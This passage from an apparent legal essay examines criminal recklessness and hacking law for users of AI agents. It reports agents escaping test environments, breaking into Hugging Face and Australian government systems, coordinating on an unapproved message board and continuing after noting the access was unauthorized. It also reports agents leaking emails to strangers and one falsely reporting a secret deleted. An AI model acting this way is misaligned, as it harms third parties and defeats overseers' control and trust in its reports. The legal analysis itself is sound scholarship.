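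or about 23%. For a single task the risk is only 0.05%. If a substantial risk had to be at least 5%, no single task would come close, but the year as a whole would pass easily.

The figure also depends on how the harm is described. If a fifth of these criminal acts are break-ins, the chance of a break-in during the year is only about 5%.

The argument for judging the whole year is that the user made one real decision, to let the agent run unattended, and each of the 520 instructions followed from it. A Texas case that Simons discusses lends this some support. A driver may have fallen asleep at the wheel before a fatal accident, and so may not have been aware of any danger just before it happened. The court upheld a verdict of reckless manslaughter because the jury could consider whether the driving in general was reckless and did not have to focus on the instant before the collision.

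The main objection concerns scale. A company that gives the same agent 100,000 tasks a year should expect about 50 criminal acts, and can be practically certain of at least one. If a court added up all the company's tasks, it would find that the company knew a crime would happen, which is a more serious level of fault than recklessness, even though each task is as safe as the small user's. Nobody says that large delivery companies knowingly injure pedestrians, though they can be just as certain that one of their vans will eventually hit someone.

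Adding up the tasks also adds up their benefits. If each task saves the user half an hour, the year saves 260 hours, and the ratio of benefit to risk stays the same. Assessing the risk over a year instead of per task therefore matters a great deal to whether it is substantial, but much less to whether it is justified. It still matters somewhat to justification, because a precaution such as an approval step may take only an afternoon to set up and then cover the whole year.

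A court should assess the risk created by the specific act the prosecutor relies on. If the charge rests on a decision in January to run the agent unattended, the jury should consider the whole risk that decision created, along with everything the user hoped to gain from it. The jury would still have to judge whether the risk was "substantial" by more than its numerical size, or large companies would be reckless simply for being large. If the charge rests on one instruction in June, the jury should consider the risk of that task.

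The average risk may be misleading for a single task. Suppose 20 of the 520 tasks are sales of goods with a hidden defect, and nearly all the risk comes from them. The chance of a crime during the year is still about 23%, but each of the 20 sales carries a risk of about 1.3% and the other 500 tasks carry almost none. A user who knows this and treats all the tasks alike is much closer to being reckless about those sales.

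The value of the task also matters. A small risk of a false statement may be justified to get urgent information to tenants without heating, but not to sell a few more raffle tickets. The user can also compare the agent with whoever would otherwise do the task. If temporary staff would lie to customers in one in every 1,000 tasks, an agent that does so in one in 2,000 halves the risk. The comparison is imperfect, because a lying employee could be prosecuted, but it is relevant to whether a law-abiding person would have used the agent.

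### *Dolus eventualis*: foreseeing a result and accepting it

Germany and many other civil-law countries have no general category of recklessness between intention and negligence. Their courts often apply *dolus eventualis*, a form of intention that covers a person who foresees that a result is possible and accepts it. A person who foresees the result but seriously trusts that it won't happen is only negligent.

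A person can accept a result without welcoming it. In a German case from 1955, two robbers decided to knock their victim out with a sandbag instead of strangling him with a leather belt, which they realized might kill him. The sandbag failed, so they used the belt, and he died. The Federal Court of Justice upheld their murder convictions, although they would clearly have preferred him to survive.

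Suppose two users are equally aware that an agent may well lie to customers. One thinks, "If it lies, it lies." The other thinks, "It's been fine all year, so it will be fine today." An American jury could find both of them reckless. A German court might find that the first intended the deception and the second was merely negligent, which could decide the case because German fraud requires intention. *Dolus eventualis* is enough for the deception itself, provided the defendant also aimed at an unlawful gain. The German approach recognizes a real moral difference between indifference and misplaced trust, but it also favors optimistic defendants and depends on an attitude that few users will have written down. Simons notes a suggestion that "disregard" in the Model Penal Code might itself imply the first user's kind of acceptance, and not merely going ahead despite being aware of the risk.

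International criminal law has a similar problem with autonomous weapons. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for combatants. Under pressure for results, the general dismisses the concerns and lets the weapon operate independently in a city, where it destroys a school. The general does not want to kill children and cannot be sure that the weapon will.

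The outcome depends on which law applies. Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise, so recklessness is generally not enough. But the Red Cross commentary on a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions includes recklessness in the mental state required for the war crime of attacking civilians. It describes recklessness as accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same approach. Coco concludes that the general could be guilty as a perpetrator under the 1977 addition.

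The general is an easy case because the earlier mistakes were of the same type as the fatal one. Coco suggests more broadly that this approach would cover people who foresaw that a machine might err and had reason to be cautious. That goes too far if it means any error. A general who knew only that the weapon's batteries sometimes failed has not accepted an attack on a school. Coco reports another view that would suit ordinary users better, which is that their knowledge should concern the effects to expect in a particular setting rather than the system's technical details.

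### The third phone seller

The third phone seller had no suspicion about this sale, but knew that agents of this kind sometimes lie to get a task done, and let the agent run anyway. The seller therefore foresaw the type of harm that occurred, which was a false statement by the agent. If recklessness were enough for fraud, the verdict would depend mainly on how often the seller thought such agents lied, and whether it was reasonable to run that risk to sell used phones by Friday.

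Recklessness as such is not the test for fraud in either country, though English law comes close. Under the Fraud Act 2006, it is enough that the defendant knows a statement might be untrue, which is much like the awareness that *G* requires. In *R v Augunas* (2013), the Court of Appeal held that the defendant must actually know this, so it is not enough that a reasonable person would have known.

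The Act refers to knowledge about the representation itself, and the third seller had no particular statement in mind. A prosecutor could respond that the seller knew anything the agent wrote might be untrue, and that this covers every message. Even if a court accepted that argument, the jury would still have to find the seller dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people, given what the seller actually believed. Someone who regards a lie as a remote possibility and expects honest sales is probably not dishonest. The answer would be different for a seller who believed the agent lied in one in three sales of worn goods and kept using it because the lies worked.

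In American wire fraud cases, some federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, let a jury treat reckless indifference to whether a statement is true as equivalent to knowing that it is false. This makes knowledge easier to prove, but the prosecutor must still prove that the seller meant to deceive and cheat buyers. A general awareness that AI agents sometimes lie is weak evidence of that intent.

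On these facts, the third seller is probably not guilty of fraud in either country. The seller would be more likely to be convicted in England if the agent had been selling shares, because recklessness is enough for the English offense of making false statements to investors. If the court treated the agent's statements as the seller's own, the jury would have to decide whether it was unreasonable to let the agent write to investors with nobody reading the messages, when agents of that kind were known to lie.

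## What users can now be expected to foresee

The example stipulated that the third phone seller knew agents of this kind sometimes lie. In a real trial the prosecutor would have to prove what the seller knew, and might start with what anyone who followed the news knew. By late 2026 such a person would have known a good deal about harmful acts by AI agents, but mostly about break-ins and leaks rather than lies to customers. The break-ins happened while AI laboratories were training or testing their own models.

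### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents the kind of access that an enthusiastic private user might. They set up the agents with OpenClaw, a free program for running a personal AI assistant. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual computer, access to a chat server and unrestricted power to run commands, and the agents also handled email. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

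One researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password in confidence, then asked it to delete the email that mentioned the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting the whole account. After checking that she was sure, it wiped its own mail setup, which its owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

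Another researcher, who also had no authority over Ash, told it that time was running out and got a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. A different agent, Jarvis, refused to give out the Social Security number in an email. When the researcher asked for the entire email instead, Jarvis handed it over, including the number, the bank account and some medical details.

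In all three cases a stranger asked for the harmful step, and the owner was among the victims. This danger differs from that of an agent that breaks the law to finish its owner's task. These agents hardly ever started anything themselves, and they kept asking for instructions even when their owners had told them to act independently, although software faults may explain some of that. An accountant who had read the study would know that an agent in charge of a mailbox might give clients' tax returns to a persuasive stranger, but would have learned much less about whether the agent might break into a bank.

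The study gives no failure rate either. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches, but they were trying to show that such failures occur, and twenty experts trying to cause failures do not represent ordinary customers. The nearest evidence on lying in business is still Gervais and Nay's simulated negotiations, in which agents invented budget limits. Inventing a budget limit is very different from calling an old battery new, but it is still a false statement that nobody asked the agent to make.

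### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported a break-in to the police before it knew that the intruders were OpenAI's models. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Some agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They escaped the test environment through flaws in an internal service for downloading software, and entered Hugging Face's systems using leaked credentials and flaws they found there. They ran code on dozens of its servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories.

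Nobody had told the agents to carry out the attack. They coordinated it over several days on a message board they had improvised without OpenAI's approval, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation group, wrote the report with a contractor from Redwood Research. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized but continued anyway, while others declined to take part.

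The agents were also under unusual pressure. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the company had left off many of its usual safeguards to measure what its models could do.

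Other laboratories reported similar incidents. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's models hacked into three other organizations during testing. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" after a model reached the internet during a test and hacked another company, and Google had made a similar disclosure by late September. Several of these cases may involve the same contractor. *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, traces incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a faulty test environment run by Irregular, an Israeli firm.

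AI agents have also targeted government websites. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologizes for its models' unauthorized access to Australian government websites in June, during internal training and evaluation. In the worst case, an experimental model retrieved internal files and credentials from a statistics service for Medicare, the country's public health system, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached medical records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website.

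None of this shows how often an ordinary user's agent will break into something. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacks the surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software. For example, if a model attacked those systems in 1 of every 20 runs without these instructions and software, a hundredfold drop would make that 1 in 2,000. Even those runs would all involve a hacking task, which few people give an agent when they want help with something like booking a flight.

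But the hundredfold drop comes from ChatGPT's particular setup, and some users run agents without a similar one. Shapira and colleagues point out that OpenClaw, when installed on a personal computer, can by default access all the files, credentials and services on that machine. A user who runs it that way may face conditions closer to the laboratories' than to a ChatGPT customer's.

### The argument from notice

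Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on cybersecurity and AI governance, thinks only the first organization to have such an incident could say it did not know an agent might act like that. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Kajunju's view that nobody can say so after a second, third or fourth case, and that a further incident would be "at a minimum knowing". Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, made a similar point to Tucker by comparing a careless company to a tiger's owner who does not intend the tiger to do something bad but knows that it could, and still puts no lock on the cage.

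Both were talking about AI companies, but a prosecutor could make the same argument about a user. It works well against the defense that nobody could have imagined an agent doing such a thing. A user whose agent broke into an airline's booking system in May 2026 might have persuaded a jury of that, but by October the jurors would have read about such cases themselves.

A handful of break-ins among an unknown but surely enormous number of runs does not establish a user's knowledge in the *Model Penal Code*'s sense, because it does not make a break-in by any one user's agent practically certain. At most it helps to show recklessness. Whether the break-ins were themselves crimes is a separate question.

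A warning can count against a defendant only from the day it arrived. Kajunju's count also implies that each company ignored warnings from the incidents before its own, but news of the incidents did not arrive in that order. The Australian intrusion happened in June, before the one at Hugging Face, but Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI learned of it only in mid-August, and the public heard about it from the prime minister on September 23. If the OECD entry is right, a single faulty test environment was behind cases at three companies, and the second and third may have happened before anybody had announced the first.

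AI laboratories learn of warning signs before anyone else. An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". Anthropic disclosed in April that one of its models had gained unauthorized access, which came to light when the model emailed a researcher. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI said nothing publicly for weeks about agents that had hijacked a German wiki to use as a message board, and confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

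The law also doesn't require companies to disclose most such incidents. California and New York require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but Booth explains that this covers only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The public therefore usually learns of a smaller break-in when the company or the victim chooses to disclose it, or a journalist finds out. So a prosecutor cannot assume that a user already knew what a laboratory's engineers had learned a month earlier.

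### A laboratory, a travel agency and a traveler

An operator's ability to deny foreseeing harm depends a great deal on who the operator is. OpenAI's records show that a laboratory can receive very specific warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responding staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

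Even here the prosecutor would have trouble proving the required state of mind. OpenAI maintains that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand what the message board meant. If so, the company's knowledge was divided among several people, and perhaps none of them had the full state of mind required. What each person foresaw also matters. Someone who knew only that agents were damaging OpenAI's own systems is like the user whose sprinklers flooded the neighbor's cellar. The team that saw agents reaching the internet in May was closer to foreseeing harm to outsiders.

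A travel agency has nothing like those records, but it may have received an official warning. On July 24, three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice to government and businesses of every size about the opportunities and risks of AI agents. If the travel agency's IT manager opened it and a sales director later set an agent to find cheap fares, the notice would be good evidence of what the manager knew. To use it against the director, the prosecutor would need some sign that the manager passed it on. The director could also argue that the notice described a test of models' hacking ability, which seemed unrelated to booking flights.

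The traveler who wanted the cheapest flight to Lisbon may have heard on the radio that "AI hacked Medicare" and assumed that criminals had used AI to do it. A jury may infer that somebody who follows the news had heard about the intrusions, and a message such as "hope mine doesn't hack anyone like OpenAI's did" would make that inference much stronger. But the inference is still about what one person knew, and that person can answer that they never saw the story or did not connect it with their own agent. That answer would matter less if the offense required only negligence.

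Nelson's tiger comparison doesn't fit this traveler well. Everyone who keeps a tiger knows it is dangerous, but someone who installs a shopping agent can't easily tell whether the agent is, and the news so far has mostly been about dangerous behavior by agents in laboratories.

Knowing the details of the reports may incriminate a user more than knowing only the headlines. OpenAI's agents took greater risks when they were stuck on tasks they could not solve. Suppose the traveler knows this, sees that the cheapest fare on sale is €90, and tells the agent to find one for €20 and not to stop until it succeeds. That traveler has knowingly recreated the condition OpenAI described. The case would be much weaker against someone who had read only that "AI agents go rogue" and asked for the best available price.

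The news also has to concern the type of harm the agent caused. Reports about Hugging Face and Medicare would help to show that a user foresaw a break-in, but would do little to show that a phone seller foresaw a lie. For that, a prosecutor might cite Smalley and Greig's late September report that OpenAI had decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of concerns about its tendency to deceive users. But the phone seller was using a different agent, and might fairly have concluded that companies don't release agents that lie.

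### Product warnings

A warning on the product avoids some of these difficulties because it is about the agent the user actually has. Its value as evidence depends on how specific it is. "AI can make mistakes" covers everything from a misspelled name to a burglary, so it is no better as evidence than the shopkeeper's headline about "legal trouble". "This agent may try saved passwords on sites you have not approved" is stronger evidence. A user who reads that and then connects a password manager has foreseen an unauthorized login, even without knowing which site it would be.

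A warning helps show that the user foresaw the risk only if the user read it. A record that somebody clicked "I understand" proves that the warning was on the screen, but most jurors will know from experience that people click through such screens without reading them. It would be stronger evidence if the user had acted on part of the warning, for example by switching off purchases but leaving passwords connected when the same paragraph warned about both.

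A developer's statements to users can also help the defense. If the product page promises that the agent always asks before signing in to a new site, a user who believed the promise had reason to think the risk was very small. The belief has to be genuine, and it will be hard to maintain once the agent has signed in somewhere without asking.

### The user's own logs

The record of an agent's past actions is usually the best evidence of what its user could foresee, because the software, the permissions and often the type of task are the same. Failed attempts count too. Suppose that in March the agent guessed at a hotel's staff password until the site locked it out, and the user wrote to the hotel to apologize. The attempt did no harm, but from then on the user knew that this agent guessed passwords.

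An unopened log entry does not prove that the user knew what the agent had done, and a summary written by the agent may be wrong. If Ash's owner had relied on Ash's report instead of looking in the mailbox, he would have believed that the email was gone. A user who reads only "task completed, no issues" each evening may be honestly mistaken about what the agent has been doing. The detailed log on the same computer would show what the agent did, but not what the user believed.

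Repairs are harder to interpret. After the outage in early July, OpenAI blocked the routes its agents had used, removed the shared credential from new work and restarted its tests on July 7. By the next day the agents had found another way out. A user might likewise add "never guess a password" after the trouble with the hotel and start the agent again. The new instruction proves that the user had noticed the danger, but it is also some evidence that the user believed it was over. That belief is easier to accept after the first repair than after the third, particularly if each repair only added a sentence to the instructions and the agent kept all its access.

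The third phone seller might have a record of this kind. Suppose the same agent sold some used tablets from the same account in August, and the seller refunded a buyer because the agent had falsely promised a new screen. That refund would help a prosecutor more than everything published about Hugging Face. It would show that the seller already knew this agent had misrepresented the condition of used goods when giving it 200 phones to sell by Friday.

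## Hacking laws applied to unplanned intrusions

Hacking laws are a good test of the fault concepts because they treat entering a computer and damaging it as separate elements, and often require a different state of mind for each. Lawyers also turned to these laws in 2026, after the AI laboratories' agents broke into outside systems that nobody had told them to enter. Similarly, a small business that only wants to know what a rival charges could find that its agent has broken into the rival's system.

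### Fault for entering and fault for damaging

When an agent gets into a computer without permission, the most likely charges are four offenses under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030.

| Offense | Fault for the access | Fault for the damage | Longest prison term for a first offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2): obtaining information | Intentional | No damage needed | 1 year, or 5 years if, for example, the motive was commercial or the information was worth more than $5,000 |
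| (a)(5)(A): intentional damage | No access needed, but the person must knowingly cause the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Intentional | 10 years if a listed harm follows (more for serious injury or death), otherwise 1 year |
| (a)(5)(B): reckless damage | Intentional | Reckless | 5 years if a listed harm follows, otherwise 1 year |
| (a)(5)(C): damage and loss | Intentional | None | 1 year |

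The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 within a year, physical injury, and damage to ten or more computers. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, which includes deleting an entry from a price list but not copying the list, however valuable it is. "Loss" includes the victim's reasonable costs of responding, so an intruder who changes nothing may still cause a loss.

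The reckless-damage offense seems to suit AI agents because recklessness does not require a plan. *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) for the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggests how a prosecutor might use it against an AI company that gave a highly capable model the task of exploiting software flaws, switched off its safeguards and left it some route to the internet. Those actions could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk.

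This would prove only half of the offense. The word "recklessly" applies to causing the damage, and the statute also requires that the person "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization. An older Justice Department manual, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, calls the offense "Intentional Access and Reckless Damage". Switching off the safeguards may show how the company regarded the risk of damage, but it doesn't show that anybody there meant to enter someone else's system.

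The intentional-damage offense has no access element, but it is still hard to apply to the user of an AI agent. The defendant must knowingly cause the transmission of a program or command and must intend the damage. The user often doesn't know which commands the agent will send, and usually doesn't want any damage.

None of the four offenses therefore covers a person who wanted neither a break-in nor damage but recklessly let software break into a computer and do damage there. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the offense of obtaining information, and a Senate committee explained that it wanted to exclude mistaken, inadvertent or careless access. Holding people responsible for damage they did not want is less harsh when they chose to break in.

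### Why Robert Morris lost his appeal

The appeals court in New York made the same distinction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm to expose weaknesses in network security. It entered computers through flaws in common programs, including one for email, and by guessing passwords.

Morris had tried to keep the worm from slowing anyone's machine. He designed it to check whether each computer already had a copy, and normally to leave if the computer reported one. But he worried that administrators would program their computers to report a copy falsely, so he had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would make this check, and computers around the country crashed or became unusable.

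On appeal, Morris argued that the government should have had to prove he intended the damage. The court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, because an earlier version of the statute had repeated the mental-state requirement before the words about damage and Congress had removed the repetition. Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authorization, because he had accounts on some computers connected to the network. The court rejected this too, because he had designed the worm to reach computers where he had no account. Congress has since rewritten the damage offenses, but (a)(5)(C) still requires intent only for the access.

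Cohen and colleagues count *Morris* in favor of a case against AI companies, since the worm spread and did damage without further direction from its creator. But only the scale of the disruption surprised Morris, whereas when an agent guesses an airline's password while looking for a cheap flight, the entry itself is unexpected. Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia found intent adequately alleged against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused unintended damage. That case also differs from the agent's, because the carmaker sent the update into the car on purpose.

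Security testing falls in between. Suppose a user tells an agent to look for weaknesses in the user's own network, and the agent crosses into a supplier's. The user wanted the agent to hack, but only into computers the user could authorize it to access. In *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory to companies, the law firm Alston & Bird treats a similar case as the hardest of three and thinks criminal intent would be difficult to establish without earlier warnings. If the user had instead told the agent to test "everything you can reach", knowing that it could reach the supplier, the user's position would be very close to Morris's.

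### A password for a rival's prices

Suppose a furniture maker asks an agent to find out what a rival charges. The rival's public website shows only retail prices. The agent searches the furniture maker's mailbox, finds an old forwarded email containing a password for the rival's dealer site, logs in and copies the wholesale price list. While looking for a download button, it also cancels a dealer's order.

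Following *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a court might well decide that the furniture maker accessed the dealer site. But the access was not intentional, so the charge of obtaining information fails. The canceled order is damage because the agent altered the rival's data. Even if the furniture maker knew that the agent tended to click the wrong buttons, the reckless-damage and damage-and-loss offenses still fail because they also require intentional access. The intentional-damage offense fails because the furniture maker did not want to cancel anyone's order.

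Now suppose the agent stops at the login page, reports that it has found a dealer's password, and asks whether to use it. The furniture maker clicks "yes". The access is then intentional, and the furniture maker knows that the password belongs to somebody else. The maximum sentence for obtaining the prices is five years, because the purpose was commercial advantage. The furniture maker can now be liable for the canceled order as well. If the furniture maker was aware of a substantial risk that the agent would change something on the site, the damage was reckless. If that never crossed the furniture maker's mind, (a)(5)(C) still applies as long as the rival suffered a loss, such as the cost of restoring the order, because the furniture maker, like Morris, intended the access if not the damage.

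An instruction can have the same effect as the click. A furniture maker who tells the agent "Get their dealer prices, and log in as one of their dealers if you have to" expresses a conditional intent to enter. Reading the list the next morning does not show that intent, even if the list is headed "dealers only", because the access is already over. Telling the agent to fetch the new list every Friday would be a new act, and the furniture maker would then know where the list came from.

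Suppose instead that the furniture maker is also one of the rival's dealers and so has a real account on the site. The furniture maker tells the agent to log in with that account and change the customer number in the web address to see another dealer's discounts. The statute calls this exceeding authorized access, which is enough for the offense of obtaining information. But the two damage offenses that involve access apply only if the access is "without authorization", so if the agent cancels an order during that session, the furniture maker may not have committed either of them.

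The difficult case is a user who gave a vague instruction knowing that the agent sometimes guesses passwords. Alston & Bird expects courts to ask whether the unauthorized access was a sufficiently foreseeable consequence of the instruction, and thinks willful blindness could be especially important. Foreseeability is the wrong test for an offense that requires intent. Willful blindness could help prove that the user knew a login was unauthorized, but it is a poor substitute for intending to log in, particularly since the Senate committee described intentional access as a person's "conscious objective".

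### What federal prosecutors have to prove about awareness

The Justice Department's charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, last updated in May 2022, may keep some of these cases out of court. Under the policy, federal prosecutors will not charge access "without authorization" unless the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made it unauthorized. They might prove this knowledge from technology meant to keep people out, a clear message telling the defendant to stay out, or what the defendant said and did.

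Using an agent weakens the first kind of evidence. A human intruder who sees a login page usually learns from it that the area behind it is private, but here only the agent encountered the page. A letter in which the rival told the furniture maker to keep off the dealer site would be much better evidence of awareness. Even so, someone can know that a site is off limits without knowing that an agent is about to enter it.

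Under the policy, the Justice Department also does not charge users with exceeding authorized access merely because they or their agents violated the terms of service of a site open to the public. If the rival's terms forbid automated price checks and the agent only reads the public pages, federal prosecution is very unlikely. But the policy is guidance for prosecutors and gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, and the department could change it without Congress's approval.

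### The Computer Misuse Act 1990

Under section 1 of the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense if they cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the intended access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years.

This makes the conduct element easy to prove. Typing an instruction to an agent already causes a computer to perform a function, so a court need not decide whether the agent's later login counts as the user's act. Guilt depends on the access the user intended to secure. The furniture maker who asked for prices intended to access whatever the rival let people see. That access was authorized, so the furniture maker is not guilty under section 1, however the agent got the dealer list.

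A user who types "log in as their sales manager" may be guilty under section 1 even if the agent refuses, because the offence does not require anyone to gain access. On the same facts, an American prosecutor would have to charge an attempt. Section 1 also does not require the user to have a particular computer in mind, so "get into any competitor's system you can" is specific enough.

Section 3 has a maximum sentence of ten years. It covers a person who knows that their act in relation to a computer is unauthorized, and who either intends to impair the computer or its data or is reckless about doing so. Causing an act counts as doing it. As in the American reckless-damage offense, recklessness is enough for the harm but not for the trespass. Section 3 is broader in one respect, because it doesn't require access to the computer.

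That difference could decide a case where the agent never uses a password. Suppose it checks the rival's public prices thousands of times a minute until the website goes down. In the United States, the access was probably authorized because the site is open to everyone, and the intentional-damage offense requires that the user meant to impair the site. In England, the user need only have been reckless about overloading it, provided the user also knew the requests were unauthorized.

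Proving that knowledge may be hard. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that a company's implied consent to receiving email does not cover messages sent to disrupt its system. Someone who only wanted prices had no such purpose, and may have assumed that a public website accepts visitors of every kind. That assumption would be hard to maintain after the rival had written to complain.

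### The argument over charging the laboratories

In 2026 American lawyers argued about these points mainly as they applied to the AI laboratories. On September 30 Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the OpenAI intrusion. Johnson reports that Ohm thought the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession.

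Ohm's substitution is effective rhetoric, but it adds a mind, which the AI agent lacks. American law can attribute an employee's intent to the company if the employee was acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. For a private user, the comparison leads to an acquittal. If the furniture maker had asked a human assistant for the rival's prices, and the assistant had secretly logged in with a stolen password, only the assistant would be guilty. Ohm acknowledged at the same hearing that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

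Two former Justice Department officials doubted that the CFAA covers the intrusions. Leonard Bailey, who headed the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current statute. Kiran Raj, a former senior official who specializes in cybersecurity law, told Tucker that an agent "may intentionally be doing something", but that it would be pretty hard to attribute that intention to the company.

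Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, was more optimistic about a prosecution. Tucker reports his view that the department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents", and that if an agent then got loose and did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. But if he had the CFAA's reckless-damage offense in mind, Bailey and Raj have the stronger argument, because prosecutors would still need to find somebody who intended the access.

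FBI director Kash Patel suggested an even narrower focus at a congressional hearing in September. He said the bureau should pursue people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", and should not punish someone whose lawful creation a criminal later altered. He did not address people who run a model carelessly.

At the end of July, Alston & Bird knew of no case on criminal liability under the CFAA for autonomous hacking by AI agents. As of September 24, the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation into any of the intrusions, according to Tucker. In early October, the lawyers who spoke to Johnson were still discussing which laws might apply.

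### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, the month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Section 4, as Cohen and colleagues quote it, directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of section 1030 against anyone who uses AI to "illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order gives the example of "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

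A president can tell prosecutors which crimes to pursue first, but cannot remove an element from a crime that Congress defined. The words "illegally" and "unlawfully" in the order also apply only if the user has already broken the law. Alston & Bird concludes that the order does not expand the CFAA. The order makes prosecution more likely for the furniture maker who clicked "yes", but it doesn't make the one who only asked for prices guilty.

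Cohen and colleagues overstate the change when they write that companies may now face exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". The criminal offenses were the same in August as in May. They sensibly advise companies to record why they relaxed a safeguard, how they meant to contain the agent and who approved the decision. But a prosecutor could also use such a record to prove that the company was aware of the risk.

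### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the statute itself. They announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, in a news release that Targeted News Service carried. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had introduced the bill, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they had announced plans to introduce it. The proposal faces opposition because the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

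According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the CFAA to create criminal and civil liability for operators and developers of AI agents. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that the agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards against it in place. The US Attorney General and the state attorneys general could prosecute both.

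The developer offense is stricter, because "should have known" does not require awareness. A leading laboratory would also struggle to claim that it could not have known its agent was able to hack, because the laboratories test their models for that ability. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. A laboratory testing its own model would be both operator and developer, so a prosecutor could choose the offense that is easier to prove. A user normally faces only the operator offense, though someone who removes the safeguards from a freely downloadable model might have to argue over whether they are an operator or a developer.

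In 葉's account of the operator offense, the agent acts recklessly and the operator has to *know* that it will. Roll Call, drawing on what Hawley had said two days before the announcement, instead describes a plan that would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. That would be a very different crime, because the recklessness would be the user's own.

If the recklessness is the agent's, a court must decide what recklessness means for software. It could ask whether a person with the same information would have been reckless to take the same step. That test is workable and would exclude freak accidents. The requirement that the operator know what the agent will do is a much bigger obstacle for a prosecutor. Very few users know that their agent will hack anything, so this offense would add little to existing law except to cover people who are sure an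 intrusion will happen but don't want it to.

If the offense requires the user to be reckless, it would fill the gap in the CFAA. A prosecutor would no longer need to show that the user meant to enter the other computer, only that the user was reckless about whether the agent would hack. If Congress took Bailey's point that hacking laws are supposed to be "technology neutral" and applied the same rule to all software, the owner of a badly written program for collecting web pages might also be at risk of prosecution, even if no AI was involved.

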